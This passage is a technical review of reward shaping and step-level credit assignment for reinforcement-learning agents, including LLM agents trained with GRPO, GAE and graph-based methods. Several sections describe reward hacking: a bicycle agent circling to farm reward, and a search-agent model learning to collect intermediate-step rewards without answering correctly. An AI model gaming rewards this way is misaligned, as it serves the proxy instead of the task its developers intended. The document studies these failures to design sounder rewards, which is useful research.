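Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward whenever it headed towards the goal. The failure came from the reward itself, not from group normalisation, because circling earned more reward than reaching the goal.

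Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), on a 1999 paper of the same title, illustrate the problem with four states in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, and every other move earns −1. Suppose a developer adds 3 for each move to the right. Moving right without reaching the goal then earns 2, while moving left still earns −1, so going back and forth earns 1 for every two moves. Without discounting, an agent that does this for long enough earns more than 100. If the developer also subtracts 3 for each move to the left, going back and forth earns −2 for every two moves, as it did before the shaping.

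### The theorem and its proof

The repaired bonus is the change in a score that rises by 3 with each state to the right. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), whose paper Klassen presents, call a score attached to states a potential, $\Phi(s)$, and the reward built from it is

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

They proved that adding this reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever the potential. They also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the original reward, may make a worse policy the best one unless the developer can assume more about the task. A particular bonus may still be harmless in a particular task.

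The proof of the first part is a sum in which neighbouring terms cancel. Let $s_1$ be the first state and $s_{T+1}$ the state in which the attempt ends. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)$. The second contributes $\gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)]$, which removes the $\gamma\Phi(s_2)$. Each later step removes a term in the same way, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

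If the potential at the end is zero, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. The return of every attempt from the same start then changes by the same amount, whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies by expected return stays the same.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can earn some shaping reward, although people sometimes summarise this result by saying that it earns none. Suppose the potential is −1 at the start and 0 at the end, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A six-step loop back to the start earns (0.99⁶ − 1) × (−1), or about +0.06. The loop also delays everything that follows by six steps, which shrinks the remaining shaping reward from 1 to about 0.94, so the total is 1 with or without the loop.

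### The potential at the end of an attempt

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Grześ with the condition that, in tasks of finite length, every end state must have a potential of zero. If the search agent reaches a state with a potential of 0.6 and then answers, the shaping reward for that last step is −0.6, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the agent could keep the 0.6 after a failed attempt, it might do best by reaching a promising state and stopping there.

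The same care is needed when an attempt hits its step limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 324 steps, discounting shrinks any leftover potential to about 4% of its value. With $\gamma = 1$, the usual choice for language models, all of it stays in the agent's return unless the code sets the final potential to zero.

Setting the potential to zero at the end of an attempt can produce misleading rewards on single steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid with a strip of deadly lava. One potential was the negative straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to be −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava ends the attempt and raises the potential from −0.5 to 0, which earns a shaping reward of about +0.5. The best step towards the goal earns only about +0.12. Over a whole attempt, the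 shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best choice, but an agent that has barely begun to learn may still favour it. Early in training, agents with this potential died in the lava more than twice as often as agents without shaping.

### A first guess at the values

Since shaping of this form can't improve on the best policy, it can only help by making learning faster. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how this works in Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated action-values and corrects one entry after each step. One learner receives shaping rewards. A second receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to each of its entries for state $s$. Given the same experiences, the two make identical corrections, because the added $\Phi$ values change the second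 learner's corrections by the same amount as the shaping rewards change the first's. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided the choice depends only on the differences between the entries for a state.

A potential is therefore a first guess at the values, and a bad guess can slow learning. According to Wiewiora, an agent whose initial values are too low may need time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal even once. If the initial values are too high, the time is polynomial in deterministic environments.

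Khabibullaev and Dandekar give the equivalent result for an agent with a critic. A critic that estimates $V - \Phi$ with shaping has the same one-step errors as a critic that estimates $V$ without shaping. GRPO has neither a table nor a critic, so it has no initial value estimate to improve. The effect of a potential in GRPO then depends on how the training code turns step rewards into credit.

### What shaping does to advantages

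The cancellation works from any step of the attempt, not just the first. The return from step $t$ changes by $-\Phi(s_t)$, so the averages over such returns change by the same amount:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad A'(s,a) = Q'(s,a) - V'(s) = A(s,a)$$

This holds for every policy, as Schulman and colleagues noted in 2015, so shaping doesn't change the true advantages at any point in training. In the earlier search example, if the potential is 0.2 at the start, 0.6 after a good query and 0.1 after a poor one, the action-values of the two queries fall from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0. The value of the start falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so the advantages are still +0.3 and −0.3.

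Estimated advantages are another matter. With those potentials and $\gamma = 1$, the four attempts at the opera-house question receive the following rewards:

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Shaping, query | Shaping, answer | Return from query | Return from answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: good query, right answer | 1 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2: poor query, right answer | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
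| 3: good query, wrong answer | 0 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4: poor query, wrong answer | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

GRPO with trajectory-level credit uses only each attempt's total, which is the return from the query. Here the totals are the outcome rewards minus 0.2. Subtracting the group mean removes the 0.2, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, as they were without shaping. The plain bonus of 0.5 in the previous section had moved them to between +1.34 and −1.34. Under this method, potential-based shaping has no effect, whether harmful or helpful. In an all-fail group, every attempt still has the same total, so the model still learns nothing.

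Some methods credit each step with all the reward from that step onwards. The answer in attempt 1 then gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the one in attempt 2 gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The subtracted number depends on the state before the answer, not on the answer, so the potential acts as a baseline that can change the noise in the update but not its average. In the earlier choice between queries earning 11 and 10, a potential of 10.5 would remove the noise, while a potential of 21 would leave as much noise as no potential.

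This also means that a potential can't provide a useful learning signal for an all-fail group under such a method, even though the credits differ. If all four attempts had failed, two after a good query and two after a poor one, every query would get −0.2. The answers would get −0.6 or −0.1, but where failure was certain, these credits would produce no update on average.

The potential does carry information when each step gets credit only for its own reward. Good queries then get +0.4 and poor ones −0.1, even in a group where every attempt fails. If the potential equals the value function, the credit is PPO's one-step error $\delta_t$, whose average for a given action is the true advantage.

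The theorem does not apply when a step is credited only with its own reward, because it assumes that an action's credit includes later rewards. If the two potentials after the query were swapped, so that a poor query led to 0.6 and a good one to 0.1, credit that includes later rewards would still favour good queries on average. Credit based only on a step's own reward would be −0.1 for good queries and +0.4 for poor ones, and nothing later would correct this.

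Schulman and colleagues describe a range of methods between these two, called generalised advantage estimation, which sums the one-step errors with an extra discount of $\lambda$ per step on later ones. At $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the step's own error, and at $\lambda = 1$ it uses the whole return minus a baseline. They show that this is the same as shaping the reward with $\Phi = V$ and then discounting more steeply, by $\gamma\lambda$ per step. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces noise but makes training depend more on how accurate the potential is.

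Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured how much computation a good estimate of $V$ takes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that it answered in one response. They cut each solution into six segments, estimated the value at each cut from four continuations, and added the change in value over each segment to the GRPO advantage of its tokens. After equal numbers of updates, this method was 1.5 percentage points ahead of plain GRPO. But the continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens, and the method finished 14.3 points behind with an equal number of tokens and 7.8 points behind with equal training time.

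In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues centred the segment credits so that they summed to zero over each solution. When these credits had a large weight, accuracy still fell by 12.4 points. Credits that sum to zero can still change the policy because each one multiplies the gradient of different tokens.

### Normalising over steps

Normalisation can undo the cancellation if the code normalises each step's reward before adding them up. Suppose a group has one attempt of two steps and one of eight, and the shaping rewards in each add up to −0.2. The mean over the ten steps is −0.04. Subtracting it from every step changes the totals to −0.2 + 2 × 0.04 = −0.12 and −0.2 + 8 × 0.04 = +0.12. The longer attempt now scores higher only because it has more steps.

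Pooling over steps also explains how an agent in Wang's experiments could collapse even though its reward was a difference of scores. *TACO* (2026) uses a difference of potentials to credit tool use, but applies this reward to groups and whole attempts under GRPO's normalisation. It therefore rightly calls the theorem a soundness argument, not a guarantee for the full method.

### Milestones and other rewards that nothing takes back

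Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, break the condition on the end potential on purpose. Their agents do long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged database. Because a program generates each task from a complete correct solution, it can score the agent's files from 0 to 1 after every step. The agent earns 0.25 times each change in the score, plus 1 if it submits work that passes. The total for an attempt is then

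$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_{\text{end}})$$

If the end potential were zero, the second term would vanish, and groups in which every attempt fails would again provide no signal. Keeping the term ranks failed attempts by progress.

The drawback is that the objective changes. Any attempt that passes earns 1.25 and any that fails earns at most 0.25, so no failure outranks a success. But training maximises the average reward over attempts, and a policy that never passes can have a higher average than one that sometimes does. A policy that passes 15% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.15 × 1.25 ≈ 0.19, while one that always stops at 90% progress averages 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225.

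In an ablation with a nine-billion-parameter model, this reward raised the mean score on a set of computing and mathematics tasks to 0.29, from 0.25 with the outcome reward alone. The share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts rose from 0.06 to 0.11. The reported fractions fit a set of 18 tasks, so the gain is one task. Rewarding the agent for its level of progress at each step, with no credit for later steps, also gave a mean score of 0.29, but it caused more attempts to run out of context before submitting. The experiment supports rewarding progress but gives little evidence about whether the reward needs to be the change in progress rather than its level.

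A one-off milestone bonus has the same structure. Let the potential be the sum of the bonuses earned so far. With $\gamma = 1$, its change at each step is the bonus just earned, so the only thing missing is a final step that subtracts the total. Suppose the search agent is right 90% of the time when it answers from memory and 60% of the time when it searches first, because the passages mislead it. A bonus of 0.5 for the first relevant passage makes searching worth up to 1.1, while answering from memory is worth 0.9. If the last step subtracted the bonus, searching would be worth 0.6, and answering from memory would again be the better strategy.

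*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which studies rewards that a language model writes as code, points out that giving a bonus only once stops an agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which trajectories the agent prefers. Shaping that isn't guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged can still be very useful. On a grid task in which the agent must find a key and open a door, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% after the language model had revised its reward code using feedback from short training runs. On a task with lava, success fell from 64.4% to 54.4%, although results varied widely between seeds.

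Papers sometimes invoke the theorem for rewards that don't cancel the final score. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) sums the changes in a learned score over a response and presents a theorem that the best policy stays the same. But the sum leaves the score of the finished response, which is an end state with a nonzero score, so among responses with the right answer, training will favour those that the scorer rates highly. The information gains in IGPO also add up to the last likelihood minus the first, and no later step subtracts the last likelihood.

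### Potentials that change

The guarantee can hold even if the potential changes during training, according to a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the paper on vision language models cites. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a model of remaining response length as a potential, and recommends keeping that model fixed because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover a potential that changes along with the policy. Both can be right because the telescoping sum only requires that the potential's value at the end of one step be the value used at the start of the next. PPO's critic changes after every update and still works as a baseline when credit includes the whole return. But when each step is credited only with its own reward, changing the potential changes the training objective.

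*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's estimate of progress towards the current subgoal as the potential. Hounwanou et al. argue that wrong estimates can slow learning but never change the best policy. But their formula scores the states before and after a step against the subgoal that was current when the step began. Suppose finding a key raises the score for "find the key" from 0 to 1, and the next subgoal, "open the door", starts at 0. The agent earns a reward of about 1, and nothing cancels it because the next step starts from 0 instead of 1. Each change of subgoal can therefore act as a milestone bonus, which they overlook in their proof.

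Their numerical check has three states and no subgoals, so it could not reveal the problem. The best policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tried, including one up to 20 times as large as the task reward. But the check also left the end state's potential in place. For a potential of 1 everywhere and $\gamma = 0.9$, they report a best return of 0.71, which is the original 0.9, minus 1 for the start, plus 0.81 for the end. Before the offset for the start, an end potential of −3 would have made finishing worth 0.9 − 2.43 = −1.53, which is worse than the −1 for staying put forever.

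Hounwanou and colleagues do not claim that their method improves performance. Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, prove that potential-based shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged for attempts of fixed length if the potential is zero at the end, and they contrast this with rewards for patterns of action. Their experiments don't test shaping, because they set the potential to zero throughout, so their gains on agent benchmarks come from the outcome reward.

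### The same best policy, but different learning

Training always stops before it has found the best policy, and the theorem doesn't cover how good the policy is by then. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how shaping affects learning in 160 PPO runs on two grid tasks, one with a wall and one with lava, each with a single opening. The agents saw only a small area around themselves. In the lava task, a potential based on the shortest path around the obstacle made learning faster than no shaping. The straight-line potential, which also satisfies the theorem's conditions, made no detectable difference. They also tried a bonus that rewarded getting closer but did not penalize moving away, as in the first bicycle experiments. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task.

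Even with the shortest-path potential, some agents with the smaller of two fields of view got stuck in loops in the wall task and never learned to reach the goal. One possible cause was a side effect of discounting. When the potential is −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, standing still earns 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = +0.01 per step. Over 324 steps at the starting distance, this adds up to 3.24 before discounting, more than the largest possible reward for reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential upwards so that standing still earned a small negative reward instead. Some runs still got stuck, so this side effect alone does not explain the loops.

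## How is credit computed for each step?

Computing a separate advantage for each step requires an estimate of the return after that step and a baseline for the state in which the agent took it. Per-step rewards help with the estimate but don't provide the baseline, and GRPO's group mean is a baseline only for the starting state. After a few steps, the attempts in a group have usually reached different states, so there may be no other action from the same state to compare with.

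### Comparing attempts at the same step number

In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this difficulty by starting with a two-step task. A seven-billion-parameter model searched Wikipedia once and then answered a trivia question. The search earned 0.2 if the tool call worked and another 0.5 if the results contained the answer. The final answer earned 1 for an exact match and up to 0.2 for correct formatting.

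Their method dates from 2025 and is the other MT-GRPO, not the outcome-only one whose tool calls deteriorated during training. It normalises the rewards at each step over the group, normalises the outcome rewards separately, and adds up everything from a step onwards:

$$\hat A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{\,l-k}\, \hat A^{\text{step}}_{i,l} + \alpha^{K-k}\, \hat A^{\text{outcome}}_i$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, discounts later terms. With two steps, the query gets its own normalised reward plus $\alpha$ times the outcome advantage, and the answer gets the outcome advantage alone. The table applies this to the four opera-house attempts, with $\alpha = 1$ and without the formatting reward:

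| Attempt | Search reward | Outcome reward | Both steps, rewards added first | MT-GRPO, query | MT-GRPO, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: good query, right answer | 0.7 | 1 | +1.34 | +2 | +1 |
| 2: poor query, right answer | 0.2 | 1 | +0.45 | 0 | +1 |
| 3: good query, wrong answer | 0.7 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 | −1 |
| 4: poor query, wrong answer | 0.2 | 0 | −1.34 | −2 | −1 |

MT-GRPO excludes the search reward from the answer's advantage, so the poor query in attempt 2 no longer lowers the credit for the right answer.

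After training, MT-GRPO answered 50.1% of validation questions correctly, compared with 33.5% for GRPO with the same rewards added into one total. Both models made working tool calls every time. Dividing the average search rewards by 0.5 shows that the search results contained the answer in 78.5% of cases for MT-GRPO and 74.5% for GRPO. The searches were therefore almost equally good, and most of the difference arose in the answer step, which is consistent with the table. GRPO with the outcome reward alone scored zero on both tool calls and answers, below the untrained model's 4.7%. That run had plainly collapsed, so it is a poor baseline.

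MT-GRPO becomes impractical for longer tasks. To compare actions fairly at every step, it has to sample $G$ actions from each state, which takes $G^{K-1}$ trajectories for a task with $K$ steps. With $G = 8$, a two-step task takes eight trajectories, a four-step task 512, and a ten-step task about 134 million. All trajectories in a group must also have the same number of steps.

Comparing the fifth step of one attempt with the fifth steps of the others takes much less compute. Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, object that this compares different states. One agent may begin its fifth step beside the microwave with the mug in its hand, while another begins it in an empty bathroom. A sensible move out of the bathroom would score below average because of where the agent began the step.

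Yao and colleagues call this a systematic bias, and it does bias the estimate of a single step's advantage. It affects training less when a step's credit includes the later outcome, because the mean of the other attempts then acts as a baseline, and a poor baseline only adds noise.

### Comparing actions at the same state

GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation), which Lang Feng and colleagues published in 2025, uses the states that several attempts happen to share. Agents doing a household task often pass through the same room, and shopping agents often open the same page. GiGPO collects all the steps that began in one state, whatever their step numbers, and compares the discounted outcomes that followed. In the notation of Cheng and colleagues, up to a change of letters, this is

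$$G_{i,t} = \gamma^{\,T_i - t} R_i, \qquad \hat A^{\text{state}}_{i,t} = \frac{G_{i,t} - \mathrm{mean}(G \text{ at this state})}{\mathrm{std}(G \text{ at this state})}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of steps in attempt $i$. GiGPO then adds the ordinary trajectory-level advantage.

Suppose four attempts to heat a mug pass through the same kitchen. In two of them, the agent opens the cabinet that holds a mug, and in the other two it goes to the bathroom. One cabinet attempt succeeds after two more steps, and the other later fails. In one bathroom attempt, the agent finds another mug and succeeds after ten more steps, and the other attempt fails. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted outcomes are 0.81 and 0 after the cabinet, and 0.35 and 0 after the bathroom.

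| Attempt | Action in the kitchen | What followed | GRPO | GiGPO, same-state part | SALT | GraphGPO, graph part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the cabinet | Success, 2 more steps | +1 | +1.57 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | Go to the bathroom | Success, 10 more steps | +1 | +0.18 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Open the cabinet | Failure | −1 | −0.87 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | Go to the bathroom | Failure | −1 | −0.87 | 0 | −1 |

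GRPO has no preference between the two actions, since each averages zero. GiGPO gives the cabinet an average of +0.35 and the bathroom −0.35, because quick success counts for more than slow success. (The last two columns belong to graph methods.)

GiGPO still scores each step by the outcome of its own attempt. In attempt 3, opening the right cabinet gets −0.87, the same as going to the bathroom in attempt 4. If no other step in the group starts from the same state, a step has nothing to be compared with, so its same-state advantage is zero and it gets only trajectory-level credit. When every attempt in a group fails, every discounted outcome is zero, so GiGPO provides no signal.

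### Joining attempts into a graph

Attempts that share states form a graph, with states as nodes and steps as edges. A method can then use one attempt's success to judge a step in another.

*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in the simplest way, by merging steps from different attempts if the starting state, the action and the resulting state all match. Merged steps all get the average of their GRPO advantages, and other steps keep their original advantages. In the kitchen example, each action occurs once in a success and once in a failure, so SALT gives all four steps zero. The later steps that separate attempt 1 from attempt 3 keep their +1 and −1.

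Averaging advantages in SALT has an effect mainly because matching steps are not quite identical. Two agents may write different reasoning before the same action, or have different earlier histories. If two steps had the same preceding text and the same response, their gradients would be identical. Apart from clipping and any weighting by length, the update would then depend only on the sum of their advantages, which averaging does not change.

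SALT defines a state as the last few action-observation pairs, and its performance depends on how many it includes. In ALFWorld, matching on only the latest pair gave poor results because it merged situations that differed in important ways. Matching on five pairs produced few merges, which made the method closer to plain GRPO. Matching on two or three pairs worked best. SALT also needs enough attempts to find matches. With four attempts per group, plain GRPO did slightly better. With eight attempts per group and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SALT raised GRPO's success rate from 81.8% to 85.2%. The extra calculation took 0.15 seconds per update, compared with 240 seconds for sampling the attempts.

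GraphGPO, the method of Cheng and colleagues, replaces the attempt's own outcome with a distance. For each state, it finds the smallest number of steps to success along any path in the graph, including paths that combine parts of several attempts. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns

$$R^{G}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{succ}}\;\omega^{\,d(s') + c(s,a)}$$

where $d(s')$ is the distance from the new state, $c(s,a)$ is the cost of the step (1 in the experiments), $\omega$ is a discount between 0 and 1, and $r_{\text{succ}}$ is the reward for success. GraphGPO normalises these rewards over the steps that leave the same state and adds the trajectory-level advantage. In the kitchen example, opening the cabinet leads to a state two steps from success in both attempts, so it gets +1 even in the attempt that failed.

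If no recorded path leads from a state to success, GraphGPO treats that state as one step further from success than the most distant state that has such a path. This avoids a very large penalty, but the path may be missing only because no sampled attempt happened to take it. A good step into a state that only one failed attempt visited would then count as a step into a dead end.

GRAFT, by Yao and colleagues, uses average outcomes instead of shortest paths. It sets the value of each final state to the outcome reward and works backwards, giving every other state the discounted average of the values that followed it. The credit for a step is the change in value:

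$$\hat A_t = \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

GraphGPO and GRAFT can rank the same actions differently. Suppose one action leads to a state from which one attempt in ten succeeds, taking two steps, and another leads to a state from which nine in ten succeed, taking four. GraphGPO ranks the first action higher because its shortest path to success is shorter. GRAFT ranks the second higher because, with the discount of 0.99 that Yao and colleagues use, its state has a value of about 0.86, compared with 0.10 for the first. GraphGPO's ranking may be better in the long run if the environment is predictable, since the agent could learn to repeat the short route every time, but it is wrong if the single success was luck. The theoretical results in the GraphGPO paper assume a deterministic environment.

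Yao and colleagues' own ablation casts doubt on their argument that GRAFT works because its credit matches the definition of the advantage. A 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 96.1% of ALFWorld tasks when the change in value was normalised over the steps leaving each state, but only 71.3% when it was not. The unnormalised version is the one that matches the definition, and it did no better than the 72.8% they list for GRPO. Normalisation has a large effect on the size of the signal. In the kitchen example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, it turns raw credits of +0.10 and −0.10 into +1 and −1.

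Building the graph and computing the credit took about 0.13 seconds per update for GraphGPO and 0.43% of training time for GRAFT. Like GiGPO, neither method can distinguish better states from worse ones when every trajectory in a group fails, because no path leads to success.

### Running the agent again from a saved state

A method can also return to a state and try again from there. VinePPO, a 2024 method for mathematical reasoning, runs several new continuations from each intermediate state and uses their average outcome as the state's value. A step's credit is the value after the step minus the value before it. This requires no critic and doesn't depend on separate attempts reaching the same state. Apart from sampling noise, the result matches the definition of credit.

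Value estimates from a few continuations can be very noisy. With four continuations from a state where the model succeeds half the time, the estimated value has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of 0.35. That is too much noise to reliably detect a step that raises the chance of success by a few percentage points. The method also takes a lot of computation. Yao and colleagues calculate that giving every state in a group of $N$ attempts as many samples as the starting state takes $N-1$ extra continuations per step, or 2,800 for eight attempts of 50 steps. Continuations took up most of the tokens in Singh and colleagues' mathematics experiment, and an agent's software must also restore the environment before each one.

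Branching only where something seems to have gone wrong takes less compute. *TREEHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) uses hindsight credit assignment to find such places.

### Credit in hindsight

If an action is more common among successful attempts than among all attempts, it probably helped. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

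The search agent from the first section writes a good query in 50% of all its attempts and in 80% of its successful ones. The hindsight ratio is therefore 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and since $V$ is 0.5, the advantage is 0.5 × (1.6 − 1) = +0.3, as before. This method is hard to apply because we can only learn how probable an action was given later success by counting many attempts from the same state.

In HCAPO, another 2026 method, the language model itself is given information about a successful outcome and scores how likely each recorded action is in light of it, as Mukherjee and colleagues describe it. HCAPO divides each score by the average score in the attempt, limits the result, and multiplies the step's credit by it. This takes extra passes through the model but no new attempts.

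Dividing by the attempt's average can rank actions differently from dividing by each action's original probability. Suppose a routine action had an original probability of 0.98 and a hindsight score of 0.99, while a decisive action had 0.1 and 0.4. The true ratios of hindsight score to original probability are about 1.01 and 4. Divided by their average of 0.695, the hindsight scores become 1.42 and 0.58, so the routine action gets more credit than the decisive one. HCAPO smooths and limits its scores, which should shrink such errors but would not reverse them.

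TreeHCA estimates the ratio from the likelihood of the reference answer, much as IGPO does. It can branch wherever a step makes the answer less likely. To do so, it returns to the state before that step, draws several alternative actions, and carries out each one. It then picks one at random, with better odds for those that made the answer more likely, and continues only that one to the end. In the experiments with Qwen3 models, each question had ten initial attempts and up to twelve branches.

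Favouring promising branches makes the tree overstate the policy's success. TreeHCA therefore weights each branch by the inverse of its likelihood ratio when it averages outcomes back up the tree. Suppose the original step halved the likelihood of the answer and led to failure, with a normalised outcome of −1. Its replacement doubled the likelihood and led to success, with an outcome of +1. The inverse ratios are 2 and 0.5, which normalise to weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The step that led to their shared starting state then gets 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, whereas a plain average would give zero.

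Mukherjee and colleagues prove that inverse weights correct exactly for choosing one alternative from a pool. In the tree, they also apply similar weights to the original step. The correction is approximate for that step, because it was not drawn from the pool and was singled out for scoring badly.

An ablation on HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one search, separates the effect of branching from that of the credit rule. With a four-billion-parameter model and one seed, training without branches reached 47.5% exact match. With TreeHCA's credit rule, random branching reached 49.0%, branching at uncertain steps 51.2%, and branching at low-scoring steps 51.8%. Replacing that rule with the one from AT²PO, an earlier tree method, lowered the 51.8% to 49.6%. The credit rule therefore seems to matter more than whether branches start at uncertain or low-scoring steps. TreeHCA took 9–11% longer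 to train than AT²PO, which also branches, so this figure excludes most of the time that branching adds. TreeHCA also needs a reference answer and an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy with a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

### Critics and generalised advantage estimation

A critic can estimate the value of a state that the agent has visited only once, because it learns from similar states in other tasks. It can even give useful credit in an all-fail group, if it has seen enough successes elsewhere. But its estimates may be wrong, and generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman and colleagues' 2015 paper, controls how far training relies on them. GAE adds up the critic's one-step errors $\delta_t$ (the reward plus the change in forecast) with shrinking weights:

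$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

In practice, the code starts at the last step and works backwards with $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat A_{t+1}$.

In the attempt with a good query and a wrong answer, the value rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the final reward is 0. With $\gamma = 1$, the errors are +0.3 for the query and −0.8 for the answer. The query's credit is +0.3 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 at $\lambda = 0.5$, and −0.5 at $\lambda = 1$, which is the outcome minus the starting value. The answer's credit is −0.8 in every case.

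A lower $\lambda$ reduces noise, but errors in the critic's predictions can then bias training. A bad potential function does the same when each step is credited only with its own reward.

For a language model, the sum can run over tokens or over steps, and this choice affects how quickly $\lambda$ reduces the weight of later errors. With $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.95$ and 200 tokens per response, an error one step later has a weight of 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, if the sum runs over tokens, and 0.95 if it runs over steps.

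Turn-PPO (2025) has its critic produce one value per step, gives the whole response one advantage, and applies PPO's limit on the probability ratio to the response as a whole. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Turn-PPO with a version of PPO that runs GAE over all the generated tokens in an attempt. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with only the outcome to learn from, Turn-PPO succeeded in 78.1% of attempts and the token-level version in 35.4%. In WebShop with a seven-billion-parameter model, however, the token-level version did better.

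VETTA, the method they propose, combines the two. One critic has separate outputs for steps and tokens, and each token's advantage is

$$\hat A_{k,j} = \hat A^{\text{step}}_k + \alpha\left(\hat A^{\text{token}}_{k,j} - \text{mean of } \hat A^{\text{token}} \text{ over response } k\right)$$

Suppose a response has a step advantage of +0.3 and three tokens with token advantages of +0.5, +0.1 and −0.3. With $\alpha = 1$, subtracting the token mean of 0.1 and adding the step advantage gives the tokens +0.7, +0.3 and −0.1. These average 0.3, so the step advantage alone determines the response's average credit.

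On WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VETTA succeeded 72.8% of the time, but only 55.0% when Chen and colleagues added the two advantages without subtracting the mean. Token advantages alone gave 67.4%. Step advantages alone gave 59.8%, or 68.0% if the critic also learned only step values, so the ranking of the two depends partly on how the critic was trained. Chen and colleagues also chose a different $\alpha$ for each benchmark, from 0.25 to 3. Where they repeated an evaluation, they resampled from the same trained model rather than training a new one.

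Their results weaken the usual objection that a critic requires too much compute. They built the critic from the first two layers of the language model instead of all 28. On ALFWorld, this cut the critic's share of training time from 25.6% to 3.8%, and the success rate rose slightly.

### A step's own reward or everything that follows

Methods without a critic must also credit each step either with its own reward alone or with all later rewards as well. If the opera-house question takes two queries, one to find the architect's name and the next to find the date, the first gets credit for the date only if later rewards are included.

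Including rewards from other steps in a step's credit adds noise. If each step's reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the sum over 50 steps has a standard deviation of 2.1, and almost all of that variation comes from the other steps.

Wei and colleagues tried both approaches with PPO on search tasks of up to four steps, using a judge model to reward single steps. When a step's credit included later rewards, the model averaged 44.7% exact match over seven datasets, against 43.2% with the outcome reward alone. They then split the attempts into separate single-step examples, each with only its own reward. The model learned to earn high rewards for intermediate steps without getting the answer right, and accuracy fell to 29.3%. Splitting the attempts was itself harmful, though, since accuracy was only 33.5% when the separate examples were rewarded for the final outcome.

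Most methods fall in between. Yao and colleagues extend GAE to their graph by adding the average changes in value along the paths that follow a step. They set $\lambda$ to 0.95 for ALFWorld, 0.8 for WebShop and 0.6 for search questions, which gives later changes more weight in the longer tasks. In their ablation, this raised ALFWorld success from 96.1% to 97.2%.

The discount $\gamma$ limits how far back credit reaches, and the limit depends on whether $\gamma$ applies per step or per token. At 0.95 per step, a final reward of 1 still contributes 0.08 to the return fifty steps earlier. Even at 0.99 per token, credit would reach back only about 100 tokens, much less than a single step in the software-engineering setup that Zhang's survey describes. Chen and colleagues use 0.95 for steps and 1 for tokens.

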